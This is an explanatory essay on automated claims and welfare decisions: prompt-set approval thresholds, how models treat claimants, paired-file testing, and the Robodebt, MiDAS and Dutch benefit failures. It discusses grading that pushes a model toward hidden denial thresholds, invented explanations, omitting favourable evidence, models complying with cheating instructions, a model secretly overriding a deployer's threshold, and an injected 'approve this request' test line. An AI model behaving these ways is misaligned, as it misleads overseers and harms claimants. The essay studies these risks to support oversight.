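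A state could also lower its error rate by training caseworkers, simplifying its rules or checking wages automatically, without necessarily excluding anyone. But the same law raised the states' share of administrative costs from 50% to 75%, starting in October 2026, which makes careful casework more expensive for them. Some evidence also suggests that states respond to error rates in ways that reduce participation. *Short Recertification Periods in the U.S. Food Stamp Program* (Kabbani and Wilde, 2003) found that requiring households to renew more often reduced both error rates and the number of people receiving aid.

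The incentive reverses for states with the highest error rates. The law delays cost-sharing for states whose error rate, multiplied by 1.5, is at least 20%, so a state just below that cutoff could have saved money by making more payment errors. A state with a rate of 13% in both 2025 and 2026 must pay 15% of benefits from fiscal 2028, while one with a rate of 13.4% can wait at least another year.

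Congress could remove much of the incentive to refuse people by counting wrongly refused benefits as errors in the same rate. In the example, this would add $14 million to both the errors and the total, making the rate $89 million / $994 million, or 9%. The state would still owe 10% of the benefits it pays, or $98 million, and driving away those households would save it only $2 million.

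## Instructing an AI model that judges people it does not work for

The incentives in a vendor's contract can affect a language model's decisions through the instructions the vendor writes. A vendor that earns money from refusals might write "deny unless the file clearly establishes medical necessity", while one paid a flat fee might write "approve if the file supports the request". Neither prompt sets a numerical threshold, but the first will probably lead to more false denials than the second.

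A model's *principals* are the parties whose instructions it should follow. In claims work, these are the company that trained the model, the vendor and the deployer. The claimant is usually a *non-principal*, someone who is affected by the model's work but can't give it orders.

### How wording sets a threshold

A deployer has to infer a language model's threshold from its decisions. It can ask an expert panel to estimate how likely each of several hundred claims is to be valid, run the files through the model, and see where the approval rate passes 50%. Here are invented results for the two prompts:

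| Panel's estimate that the claim is valid | Approved under "approve if the file supports the request" | Approved under "deny unless the file clearly establishes medical necessity" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0% |
| 30% | 40% | 5% |
| 50% | 80% | 15% |
| 70% | 95% | 40% |
| 90% | 100% | 90% |

Interpolating between the rows gives a threshold of about 35% for the lenient prompt and 74% for the strict one. Under the cost rule, these thresholds imply that a false approval is about half as bad as a false denial with the lenient prompt, and nearly three times as bad with the strict one. Approval rates rise gradually instead of jumping from 0% to 100%, so two claimants with equally strong files can get different answers.

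Tests by Yamin and colleagues suggest that writing "approve anything above 20%" into the prompt may not fix this, so a deployer still has to measure what the model does.

Sample decisions in the prompt also influence the model's threshold for approval. The model can probably learn little about the threshold from clear-cut examples, but two borderline requests that the insurer denied in 2023 give it reason to deny similar requests today. Training on thousands of old decisions has the same effect on a larger scale.

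Grading during training can move a model's approval threshold a long way without anyone noticing. Suppose a vendor penalizes the model equally for each discovered mistake. Auditors find every false approval, but a false denial is discovered only if the claimant appeals and wins, which happens for 10% of false denials. If p is the probability that a claim is valid, the model minimizes its expected penalty by approving only when 1 − p < 0.1 × p, or p > 91%, though the vendor could sincerely believe that it weighs the two errors equally.

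Grading also affects how often a model refers claims to a person. If a correct decision earns one point and a mistake or a referral earns nothing, the model scores highest by never referring. If a referral earns 0.8 points, it scores highest by referring every claim that has a 20% to 80% probability of being valid.

### A file that lacks one form

Suppose an insurer covers spinal injections for patients who have tried six weeks of physical therapy, and tells a model to "deny when documentation is incomplete". One patient's file lacks the therapy form that her clinic should have filled out. But it includes a therapist's notes on eight visits over seven weeks, and everything else is in order.

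"Incomplete" could mean that a form is missing or that a fact is unproven. The insurer probably wants to avoid paying for unproven claims, which is no reason to deny this one. But the plan might make the form itself a condition of coverage, and then a denial would be correct under the rules. A model that has only the file and the prompt can't tell which is true.

| Response | What happens to the patient | What the insurer learns |
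|---|---|---|
| Deny, citing incomplete documentation | She has to work out what is missing, and may give up | Nothing |
| Deny and name the form | She can fix the problem with one more submission | How often this form causes denials, if it counts them |
| Refer the file to a person | She waits for that person's decision | That the rule doesn't fit this file |
| Object to the insurer | She waits unless the model also refers the file | That the rule may be wrong for every such file |
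| Refuse the task | Her file goes back to the queue | Little, unless the refusal comes with a reason |

Suppose 1,000 files like this arrive in a year and 970 of the claims are valid. If 40% of patients with valid claims successfully resubmit after a vague denial, 582 go without the injection. If adding one sentence to the letter to name the form raises that share to 80%, 194 go without it, which is 388 fewer people.

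Approving all 1,000 would produce 30 false approvals, which would cost $60,000 at the earlier figure of $2,000 each. Even if the insurer counts a false denial as a loss of only $500, the 582 unpaid valid claims cost $291,000. Denying claims that are 97% likely to be valid makes sense only if a false approval is more than 32 times as bad as a false denial. The insurer almost certainly didn't intend that ratio when it wrote the instruction.

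The best response is therefore to refer the file, point the reviewer to the therapist's notes, and ask the insurer once whether the rule covers such cases. If the insurer says the form is mandatory, the model should deny the claim and name the form. Refusing the whole task seems excessive in a dispute over paperwork. Refusal would be appropriate if the insurer told the model to write that the file contains no evidence of therapy, because that statement would be false.

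Some of these responses may be technically impossible. OpenAI (2025) notes in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, that output used by an application typically has to follow a precise format. If the only valid outputs are "approve" and "deny", the model cannot refer a file or name a missing form. A deployer that wants those options has to add an output for referrals, a field for missing items and an objections channel that somebody reads.

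### What AI companies' documents say about non-principals

In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic says its model, Claude, should treat instructions from non-principals as information, not commands, but should still treat non-principals with decency and care. The standards of professional conduct it gives Claude as a starting point include not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf. They also include following a principal's policies within reasonable limits, even when Claude disagrees, and raising concerns through legitimate channels.

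None of this is specifically about adjudication, but it fairly clearly implies that, in the case of the missing form, Claude should raise the problem, not misstate what the file contains, and normally accept the insurer's answer. It is less clear whether a correct but harsh denial counts as "harming" a third party. If it did, Claude could hardly do claims work, so Anthropic presumably means wrongful harm, but the constitution doesn't define that for insurance.

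The constitution gives more specific protection to users, the people who talk to Claude directly. For example, Claude should always tell users what it can't help with, whatever the company deploying it prefers, so that they can look for help elsewhere. A patient who asks an insurer's chatbot about her claim gets this protection, but not if the insurer runs her file through the same model overnight, because she is then a non-principal rather than a user.

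OpenAI's Model Spec also ranks instructions by who gives them, in a "chain of command". Rules that nobody can override come first, followed by OpenAI's other rules, then instructions from "developers" (its name for companies that build on its models), then those from users. In the 2025 version, quoted text and documents have no authority. If a doctor's letter ends with "approve this request immediately", the model should therefore not treat that as an instruction, but the medical facts in the letter are still evidence. This is a sensible protection against claimants who hide commands in their files.

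OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the two versions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The new version rests on five values. One is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following professional norms, according to *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026). But *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules are still defaults that developers and users can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

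Nobody could previously override the rule that a model should control the side effects of its actions, but explicit instructions now can. This change may weaken the position of claimants. Mowshowitz regrets it, although according to an AI model he consulted, it made no practical difference.

For the missing form, the revised text points to much the same answer as Anthropic's. A model should raise consequences that the person instructing it may have overlooked, but should not replace that person's decision with its own. Mowshowitz quotes a passage that extends this approach to instructions from developers. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what to do in hard cases. A company may therefore not learn from them how the model should treat a claim that the evidence proves but the paperwork doesn't.

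Among its firmest commitments, OpenAI rules out using its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion". A system that wrongly denied thousands of disability claims could fit those words, but OpenAI probably had political exclusion in mind, because the same sentence mentions manipulation and eroding participation in civic processes. The ban on breaking the law is more useful to claimants, because it should stop a model from applying an illegally discriminatory rule. OpenAI also says the model should default to inaction when two of the highest rules conflict. This fits claims work badly, because inaction means a delay for a patient waiting for treatment.

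Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 focuses on keeping people in control of AI. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code should guide model development from 2027. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that it bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. The rule on reasoning could help a deployer or an auditor find out why a model denied a claim, but it would help the claimant only if one of them passed the reasoning on. The rule on shutdown protects whoever controls the system, and in claims work that party has money at stake.

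All these documents describe intended behavior. Anthropic and OpenAI, which published *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, both concede that their models don't always behave as described. Vendors who want to write similar rules for claims models have little guidance to draw on. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) found little independent guidance on writing such documents, even for AI companies.

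### The case for leaving it to the deployer

On one view, a model owes claimants only lawful and accurate work. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a general argument for this. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity but doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If it trained them to obey only instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

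This argument is quite strong for claims. A dozen insurers and several state agencies may use the same model. If its developer trained it to favor claimants, thresholds would shift at all of them at once, even though no legislature or regulator had asked for the change. An insurer also has to set premiums and explain its system to regulators, which is hard if the model sometimes departs from the insurer's rules. And when the deployer makes the rules, claimants and courts know whom to hold responsible.

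Deployers often haven't decided how the model should handle the case in front of it. For example, an insurer might write "deny when documentation is incomplete" without considering a file that proves the claim but lacks a required form. The model then has to choose how to interpret the instruction, even if it chooses to read it literally.

Market pressure is also a weak safeguard here. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude partly because it trusts that those who restrict end users too much will lose out to competitors. But most workers with job-based insurance can't easily switch insurers, because their employer picks the plan, and people on food aid have no other agency to turn to. Because so few people appeal, deployers also face little accountability. Still, these problems are a better argument for stronger oversight of deployers than for letting models overrule them.

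### A minimum that no instruction can remove

A more demanding view adds four duties that a deployer can't switch off. The model must not invent reasons, deceive the claimant, hide evidence in her favor or hide how to appeal. It can still apply any lawful threshold. For example, if an insurer wants to be 80% sure that a claim is valid before paying, the model can deny every claim below that threshold while meeting all four duties.

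A big advantage of these duties is that someone can check whether the model met them by comparing the letter or summary with the file. They also protect the deployer. If a model leaves the therapist's notes out of its summary, the person who signs off on the denial will probably agree with it, and so will an auditor who reads only the summary. The insurer's measured false-denial rate will then be lower than the real one.

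Every summary leaves things out, so a workable rule is to include anything that could change the decision of a careful reader who applies the coverage criteria. In a 40-page file, that includes the eight therapy visits but usually not routine blood-pressure readings. The duty concerning appeals also needs some flexibility. If the insurer encloses a separate sheet on how to appeal, the model doesn't have to repeat the instructions, but it shouldn't write that the decision is final.

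An invented reason is harder to define. A language model can reach a decision in one way and then write a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with it. Some models reason in text that OpenAI doesn't show to developers or users, except perhaps as a summary, so a deployer can't simply read it. At a minimum, each stated reason should be true of the file and sufficient for a denial under the rules. A deployer can also test whether the reason affects the decision. If the letter cites a missing form, for example, the deployer can add the form and run the file again. If the model still denies the claim, the letter was at best incomplete.

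These duties don't help a claimant whose insurer is honest but harsh. A model can truthfully tell a patient that her claim was denied because it had a 75% chance of being valid and the insurer requires 80%.

### Should the model weigh claimants' interests itself?

Some would go further and have the model weigh the harm to claimants when it decides. A model that reads the whole file can sometimes estimate how badly a denial would hurt a particular patient, which a fixed rule usually can't. Deployers also have a financial reason to undercount this harm, as the WISeR formula illustrates. A person reading the same file would probably feel some responsibility for the patient, and replacing that person with software that feels none removes an unwritten protection.

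But the model would be setting a threshold in secret. Suppose it decides that the insurer's 60% threshold is too strict and applies 40% instead. In the invented example of 1,000 claims, this prevents 30 false denials but costs the insurer another $50,000. Society may well be better off, but the insurer sees only that its model approves more claims than it should, and might respond with a stricter prompt or a more obedient model.

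The model also works from an incomplete file. The file mentions hardship only if somebody described it, so patients with articulate doctors or good letter-writing software would benefit most. It leaves out the patients who suffer from the extra spending, such as people on a fixed-budget program's waiting list.

A weaker version avoids most of these problems. The model follows clear instructions. When instructions are ambiguous, it chooses the reading that does less harm to the claimant and records that choice, so the insurer can correct the rule. This goes beyond the four duties, but it leaves the decision with someone accountable for it. It also seems closest to what Anthropic and OpenAI describe, although neither has committed to it for claims.

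### Adjusters, insurers' doctors and judges

Claims adjusters also work for the insurer. American insurance law generally requires insurers to handle claims in good faith, and most states forbid them to misrepresent a policy's terms or refuse a claim without a reasonable investigation. So an adjuster can be loyal to her employer without being allowed to mislead claimants. This supports the minimum duties and shows that an industry can function with them. It doesn't support weighing claimants' interests, because an adjuster who paid invalid claims out of sympathy would lose her job.

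The comparison between a model and a human adjuster is imperfect. An adjuster who notices that the form is missing can phone the clinic, complain to a colleague or testify in a lawsuit years later. A model can contact the clinic or complain to a colleague only if the deployer builds a way for it to do so, and it can't testify.

Doctors employed by insurers have duties that don't come from their employer. In *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), an Arizona appeals court let the state medical board investigate an insurer's medical director who had refused to pre-approve gallbladder surgery. The court treated the refusal as a medical decision, so the doctor's license was at stake. The threat of losing a license gives a doctor a reason to resist a bad instruction. A model has no license, and a vendor that dislikes its objections can retrain it. A similar duty to claimants would therefore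 have to bind the vendor or the deployer.

An AI model that weighs both sides of a claim resembles a judge, but it usually lacks the independence and public reasons that help give judges their authority, and its decisions may not be open to appeal either. The administrative law judges who hear Social Security disability appeals are a closer match, because they work for the agency whose money is at stake. Federal law has long exempted them from performance ratings to protect their independence, whereas a vendor routinely grades its model's decisions.

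### Experiments on language models as judges

Several experiments bear on how a model might treat a claimant, though most of them used models that are now old.

The most relevant evidence on obedience comes from *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), which reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. Participants could earn money by misreporting die rolls or taxable income, and they gave the task to a machine or another person. When the instructions plainly called for full cheating, most language models usually complied, while human agents usually refused, even though refusing cost them money. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

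The same experiments show why vague instructions are risky. When people reported die rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When they could set a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, more than 80% chose to cheat, probably because they never had to ask for a lie. An instruction like "reduce unnecessary spending" might make it similarly easy for an insurance manager to seek wrongful denials without asking for them. But the victims in these experiments were a tax authority, a charity or the experimenters' budget rather than a sick person, so the compliance rates may not carry over to claims.

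In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated on OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. The experiment used an invented war-crimes appeal and varied whether precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. The judges responded to sympathy much more than to precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, and prompts designed to make it behave more like a human judge failed.

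Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a dispute over which state's law governs a car accident. The newer GPT-5 chose the legally correct answer every time, while federal judges did so about half the time. This is encouraging for claimants with a strong case under the rules, but less so for the patient with the missing form, since a model that follows rules this strictly may also follow a badly written one. Posner and Saran's cases also had complete, tidy facts, which many claims lack.

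Older models were inconsistent. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three leading models of the time on 500 questions from real court cases, repeating each question word for word with randomness set to its minimum. All three models sometimes named different winners for the same question. These were hard cases, so a system that handles routine claims would presumably do better, but the hard claims are the ones near the threshold.

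*Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar et al., 2025), the largest study of bias, tested medical advice rather than coverage decisions. It took 1,000 emergency cases, changed only the description of the patient, such as race, income or housing, and collected more than 1.7 million answers from nine models. The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients described as rich, and often recommended basic tests or none for poorer patients with the same symptoms. A claims model with this bias might find the same scan necessary for one patient but not for another.

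None of these experiments gave a model an insurer's instruction and a valid but incomplete claim, then counted how often the model denied the claim, referred it or objected. They also don't show how current models would balance a deployer's wishes against a claimant's interests. That balance may depend more on recent training than on ability. A deployer can test its own system for this with fairly little effort.

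### Testing a prompt on paired files

A paired test gives the model two versions of the same file that differ in one respect, so a different decision must come from that edit or from randomness in the model.

1. Collect about 300 past files on which an expert panel agrees, including many borderline ones. Remove the original decision and anything that identifies the claimant.
2. Write down the right response to each edit before running anything. Changing the patient's name, the order of the documents or the fluency of the doctor's letter should make no difference. Removing the only proof of therapy should. Removing the form but leaving the therapist's notes should lead to whatever the deployer has decided, such as a referral.
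3. Add files that test obedience. Hide the sentence "approve this request" in a claimant's letter, and check that the model ignores it. In a separate test, add an instruction to leave favorable evidence out of the summary, and check that the model objects.
4. Run the files through the real software, with the same output format and the same tools, but without sending any letters. A model may behave differently if the setting looks artificial.
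5. Run every unedited file twice to see how often the decision changes by chance.
6. Count the changes in each direction. Suppose a change of name alters 24 of 300 decisions, 18 from approval to denial and 6 from denial to approval. Random changes should go both ways about equally, and a split this uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. The net effect is 12 extra denials, or four percentage points.
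7. Compare each denial letter with its file. Look for false statements, missing favorable evidence and missing information about appeals. Then supply whatever the letter said was lacking and see whether the model approves the claim.
8. Reword the prompt in several ways that should mean the same thing, and repeat the threshold measurement. If "deny when documentation is incomplete" and "approve only complete requests" produce thresholds of 60% and 85%, the wording is setting the policy.
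9. Fix the prompt and test it again on files that nobody used while fixing it. Repeat the whole test whenever the vendor changes the model, the prompt or the sample decisions.

The deployer should decide in advance which results would stop the launch. With 12 separate edits and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, there is a 46% chance of at least one false alarm, so the deployer should repeat any surprising result on fresh files before acting on it. Even if none of 300 pairs changes, the true rate of change could be about 1%, which would affect 10,000 people a year at an insurer that handles a million requests annually.

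## Testing a welfare system before it stops or reclaims payments

Paired files show whether a model applies its instructions consistently, but not whether the instructions are lawful, whether the data prove what the agency thinks they do, or what happens to people who never open the agency's letter. Several governments didn't check these things and later had to cancel debts and compensate people on a large scale.

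Most of the best-known failures involved little or no AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme did simple arithmetic on tax records. Michigan's MiDAS software followed human-written if-then rules. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal came mainly from a harsh repayment policy, although a risk model helped choose which families officials examined. Amsterdam's Smart Check did use machine learning, and the city tested it more carefully than the other three governments tested their systems, then dropped it. So a deployer has to test the rules and penalties around the software as well as the software.

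### Does the data prove a debt?

Robodebt ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes how the Department of Human Services took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the two didn't match, the person had to explain why. Anyone who failed to explain the difference got a debt.

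Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. A warehouse worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. He then loses his job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights of the year and reports this truthfully. He receives the correct payment of $600 for each of those 13 fortnights, or $7,800 in total.

His income for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. On that figure, each benefit payment should have been 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $425 lower. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of 13 × $425 = $5,525, although he owes nothing.

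Averaging works for people with steady pay, which many people on benefits don't have. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the royal commission on Robodebt, wrote on Austaxpolicy that it was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Averaging can also miss real debts. If a woman on the same benefit all year earns $300 in half of the fortnights and reports none of it, she is overpaid by $975, but averaging shows no overpayment because her average is $150 a fortnight.

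A small test would have exposed both problems. The department could have taken a few hundred closed cases with payslips for every fortnight, calculated each debt from the payslips and again from averaged annual income, and counted how many false debts averaging produced and how many real ones it missed. Annual figures might still have been useful for deciding whom to ask for payslips, but the department was wrong to treat them as proof of a debt.

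The legal check took place, but it didn't stop the scheme. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that the law required using actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, ministers received a briefing which mentioned that the plan would need new legislation. By March 3, the draft cabinet proposal didn't mention averaging and wrongly stated that no legislation was needed.

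Later internal advice seems to have assumed that an averaged debt also proved that the person had failed to report a change in income, and that failure was the legal basis for adding a penalty. The royal commission called this "an extraordinary assumption" in a passage reposted by Self-Employed Australia.

### What Robodebt cost

According to the Federal Court, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. It continued even though a tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. Robodebt was supposed to provide most of the A$1.7 billion that its budget package would save over five years. Instead, it cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

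The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Its central finding, which Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, was that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The government had already settled a class action in 2021 for about A$112 million. The commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. On June 23, 2026, the court approved a second settlement of A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs.

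About 125,000 people registered, so the average is at most A$3,800 each. People from whom the government recovered money can take a fixed A$1,750, and those who paid nothing but can show that the debt harmed them can take A$1,000. They can also ask for an individual assessment, which may bring much more, but Services Australia expects the first of those payments only in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*). Bereaved relatives can claim if a Robodebt contributed to a death and they developed a psychiatric illness as a result. People who answered the first letter with their own income details get nothing if the department based the debt on those details, because such debts didn't use averaging.

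Few officials have faced serious consequences. SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reported that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct 97 times. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* announced that two of the six people investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The Commission didn't refer them to prosecutors because key admissions can't be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

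One of the two had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026). An outside reviewer who relies on the agency's account of its system can miss even a basic flaw, so reviewers should recalculate a sample of debts themselves.

### Who has to prove what?

Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS in October 2013. The software compared benefit records with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer didn't break the wages down by week, MiDAS spread them evenly over 13 weeks, the same error that Robodebt made but over a shorter period. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes what happened next.

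MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen paperless contact got a generic email asking them to check their online account, with no mention of fraud. They had 10 days to answer, and people who used paper had 14. If the claimant didn't answer, the software recorded a finding of intentional fraud. Anyone who ticked "I needed the money" as the reason they believed they were entitled to benefits was also found to have committed fraud, even if they had denied giving false information.

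Not answering a MiDAS questionnaire is poor evidence of fraud because the system looked back six years, and many people had long since stopped checking their accounts. Suppose 1,000 people were sent a questionnaire and 10% of them had committed fraud. If 80% of the guilty and 60% of the innocent didn't answer, 80 guilty and 540 innocent people stayed silent. Only about 13% of the silent group were guilty, barely more than the 10% among everyone who was sent a questionnaire.

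For overpayments of $500 or more, claimants had to repay the money plus a penalty of four times the amount, with interest of 1% a month. To collect these debts, the agency could take tax refunds and part of people's wages. One plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo, was charged $7,095 for the overpayment and a $28,380 penalty. Her case is less clear-cut than the rules behind it, because someone had opened her online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding.

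A consulting firm had recommended automation partly because staff were reluctant to find fraud, which they thought punished claimants too harshly. The software therefore allowed accusations based on less evidence, although the state presented it as a way to make decisions faster and better. Before launch, the agency could have sent test notices to a few hundred former claimants, checked how many opened them, and phoned those who didn't reply.

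### What Michigan found when it looked again

The most often quoted figure about MiDAS, that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, comes from a partial review reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state re-examined 22,427 of 53,633 automated cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of those it re-examined.

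The state later completed its review of fraud findings. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers every finding from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed. The last column and the totals are calculated from the agency's percentages.

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Number reversed |
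|---|---|---|---|
| By software | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Started by software, then passed to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | about 44,100 |

The best estimate of the reversal rate for fully automated fraud findings is therefore 85%. In most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid and still owed the money back, but they hadn't meant to cheat, so the mistake was the accusation and the penalty. The reviewers also reversed every finding that rested only on an unanswered questionnaire, so some reversals reflect a lack of proof of fraud rather than proof of innocence.

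Estimates of how much was automated differ too. The agency thought only about 14.8% of findings might have come from what an earlier group of plaintiffs called "auto-adjudication", but in its own review it categorized 64% under "computer program". The gap probably depends on how files handled by an employee at some stage were counted. An agency that says people are involved in every decision should have to explain what those people do.

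The review also helps show how many unappealed decisions are wrong, which appeal data can't do. Claimants had settled only 4,955 of these fraud cases, about 7%, through appeals. The review did not uphold 70% of the rest. By comparison, judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions of all kinds in the year to September 2016. The two groups of cases differ, but in Michigan the lack of an appeal clearly didn't indicate that a decision was right.

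### The Michigan lawsuits

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman in December 2014. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund anyway in June 2015. Three months later it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits, and it later returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the seven Michigan Supreme Court justices held that people in his position could sue the state for damages if it had violated their constitutional right to due process and no other adequate remedy existed. Two dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a claim. A third would have kept an older test, which lets courts award damages in some cases, but thought this case didn't meet it.

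The state settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud* reports that more than 3,000 people share the settlement, so the average payment is below $6,700 before legal fees. Separately, the agency had started to refund $20.8 million after its own review.

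In January 2017 a federal judge ordered the state to stop collecting these debts until staff had reviewed each case, the Associated Press (2017) reported. But another federal judge refused to let about 67,000 people sue as a group, because MiDAS had affected them in different ways. In 2023 an appeals court ruled for the agency's supervisors because it found that the procedures hadn't violated any clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

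The agency continued to have problems with overpayments after MiDAS. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025) describes a $55 million settlement over claims filed since March 2020. The settlement affects more than 23,000 workers.

### Is the penalty proportionate?

A correct finding can still do great harm if the penalty is out of proportion to the mistake. For years, the Dutch tax authority reclaimed all of that year's childcare benefit from parents who had paid slightly less than their required share of the cost or couldn't document all of it. A parent who received €12,000 and fell €200 short on her own contribution would owe the full €12,000, 60 times the shortfall. In Michigan, people paid back five times the overpayment, before interest.

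An agency can calculate this ratio for a sample of past cases before it automates anything. Where the ratio is high, a wrong finding harms the claimant more, so the agency should require stronger evidence. Automation makes the check more urgent because it can apply a harsh rule to thousands of families before anyone hears from one of them.

In December 2020, a Dutch parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts, which had upheld the all-or-nothing approach until 2019. The government resigned in January 2021.

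The tax authority also used a self-learning risk model to choose applications for manual checks, partly based on whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The Dutch data protection authority found this unlawful and discriminatory. The model affected which families the tax authority scrutinized, but the repayment policy caused the ruinous debts and would have ruined a different set of families without the model.

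Recognized victims receive at least €30,000, and those with larger losses can claim more. By 2025, nearly 70,000 parents had applied and the government had recognized more than 40,000 of them. Many were still waiting for a decision on their additional losses, years after the government had admitted fault.

### What a flag means when fraud is rare

Risk models usually flag people for investigation. Suppose 2% of 10,000 claimants commit fraud, and a model flags 80% of them and 10% of honest claimants. It flags 160 of the 200 fraudulent claimants and 980 of the 9,800 honest ones. Only 160 of the 1,140 people flagged, about 14%, committed fraud.

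The result depends heavily on how common fraud is and how often the model raises a false alarm:

| Claimants who commit fraud | Honest claimants flagged | Total flagged | Flagged people who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 1,140 | 14% |
| 2% | 5% | 650 | 25% |
| 2% | 1% | 258 | 62% |
| 10% | 10% | 1,700 | 47% |

Catching more of the fraud barely raises the share of flagged people who are guilty. Even if the model in the first row caught every guilty person, that share would be only 17%. A vendor that advertises "80% detection" has left out this share, which is the most important number.

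The agencies' best argument for screening also rests on these numbers. If investigators checked 1,140 people at random, they would find about 23 cases of fraud. Checking the 1,140 people the model flags finds 160, about seven times as many. If a check costs $300 and stopping a fraud saves $5,000, the agency spends $342,000 to save $800,000. But if it suspends a $1,000 payment for everyone flagged, it withholds a total of $980,000 from 980 honest people, at least until it clears them. A flag can therefore be reason enough to ask someone for a bank statement but not to suspend their payment.

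Britain's Department for Work and Pensions estimated that it overpaid about £9.5 billion in 2024–25, or 3.3% of benefit spending. It attributed roughly two-thirds of this to fraud and the rest to mistakes by claimants and officials. American food aid has a higher overpayment rate, 9.26%, but that figure doesn't separate fraud from honest mistakes. These estimates show that there are overpayments to find, but not that a particular model will find them. Screening claimants also does little about mistakes that officials make.

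The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness* also argues that if the city checks an application before paying, residents don't build up debts they have to repay later. That seems right, and it is a good reason to put any screening at the start of a claim, provided the screening doesn't delay the first payment for long.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Smart Check gave each welfare application a score and sent those above 0.56 for further investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It took unusually thorough precautions. The model used 15 pieces of information, none of which was explicitly gender, nationality or ethnic background. It was a type of model that made it possible to see how each piece affected the score. One employee checked whether a flagged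 application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the decision. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too much.

The city shared its code and documents with the journalists behind Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, and ran tests for them on data it couldn't legally release. Their results for the original model show how much depends on the definition of fairness:

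| Measure | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong share of flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of the measures suggest that the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants, but the share of flags that were wrong suggests that it was unfair to Dutch applicants.

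The measures give different results partly because the groups had different rates of cases labelled "investigation-worthy". The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch cases in this data had that label, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. When such rates differ, an imperfect model can't make all of these measures equal at once. A more accurate model can sometimes narrow several gaps together, although Lighthouse argues that reducing one always widens another. The labels came from past investigations, so some of the difference in rates may reflect whom officials used to suspect.

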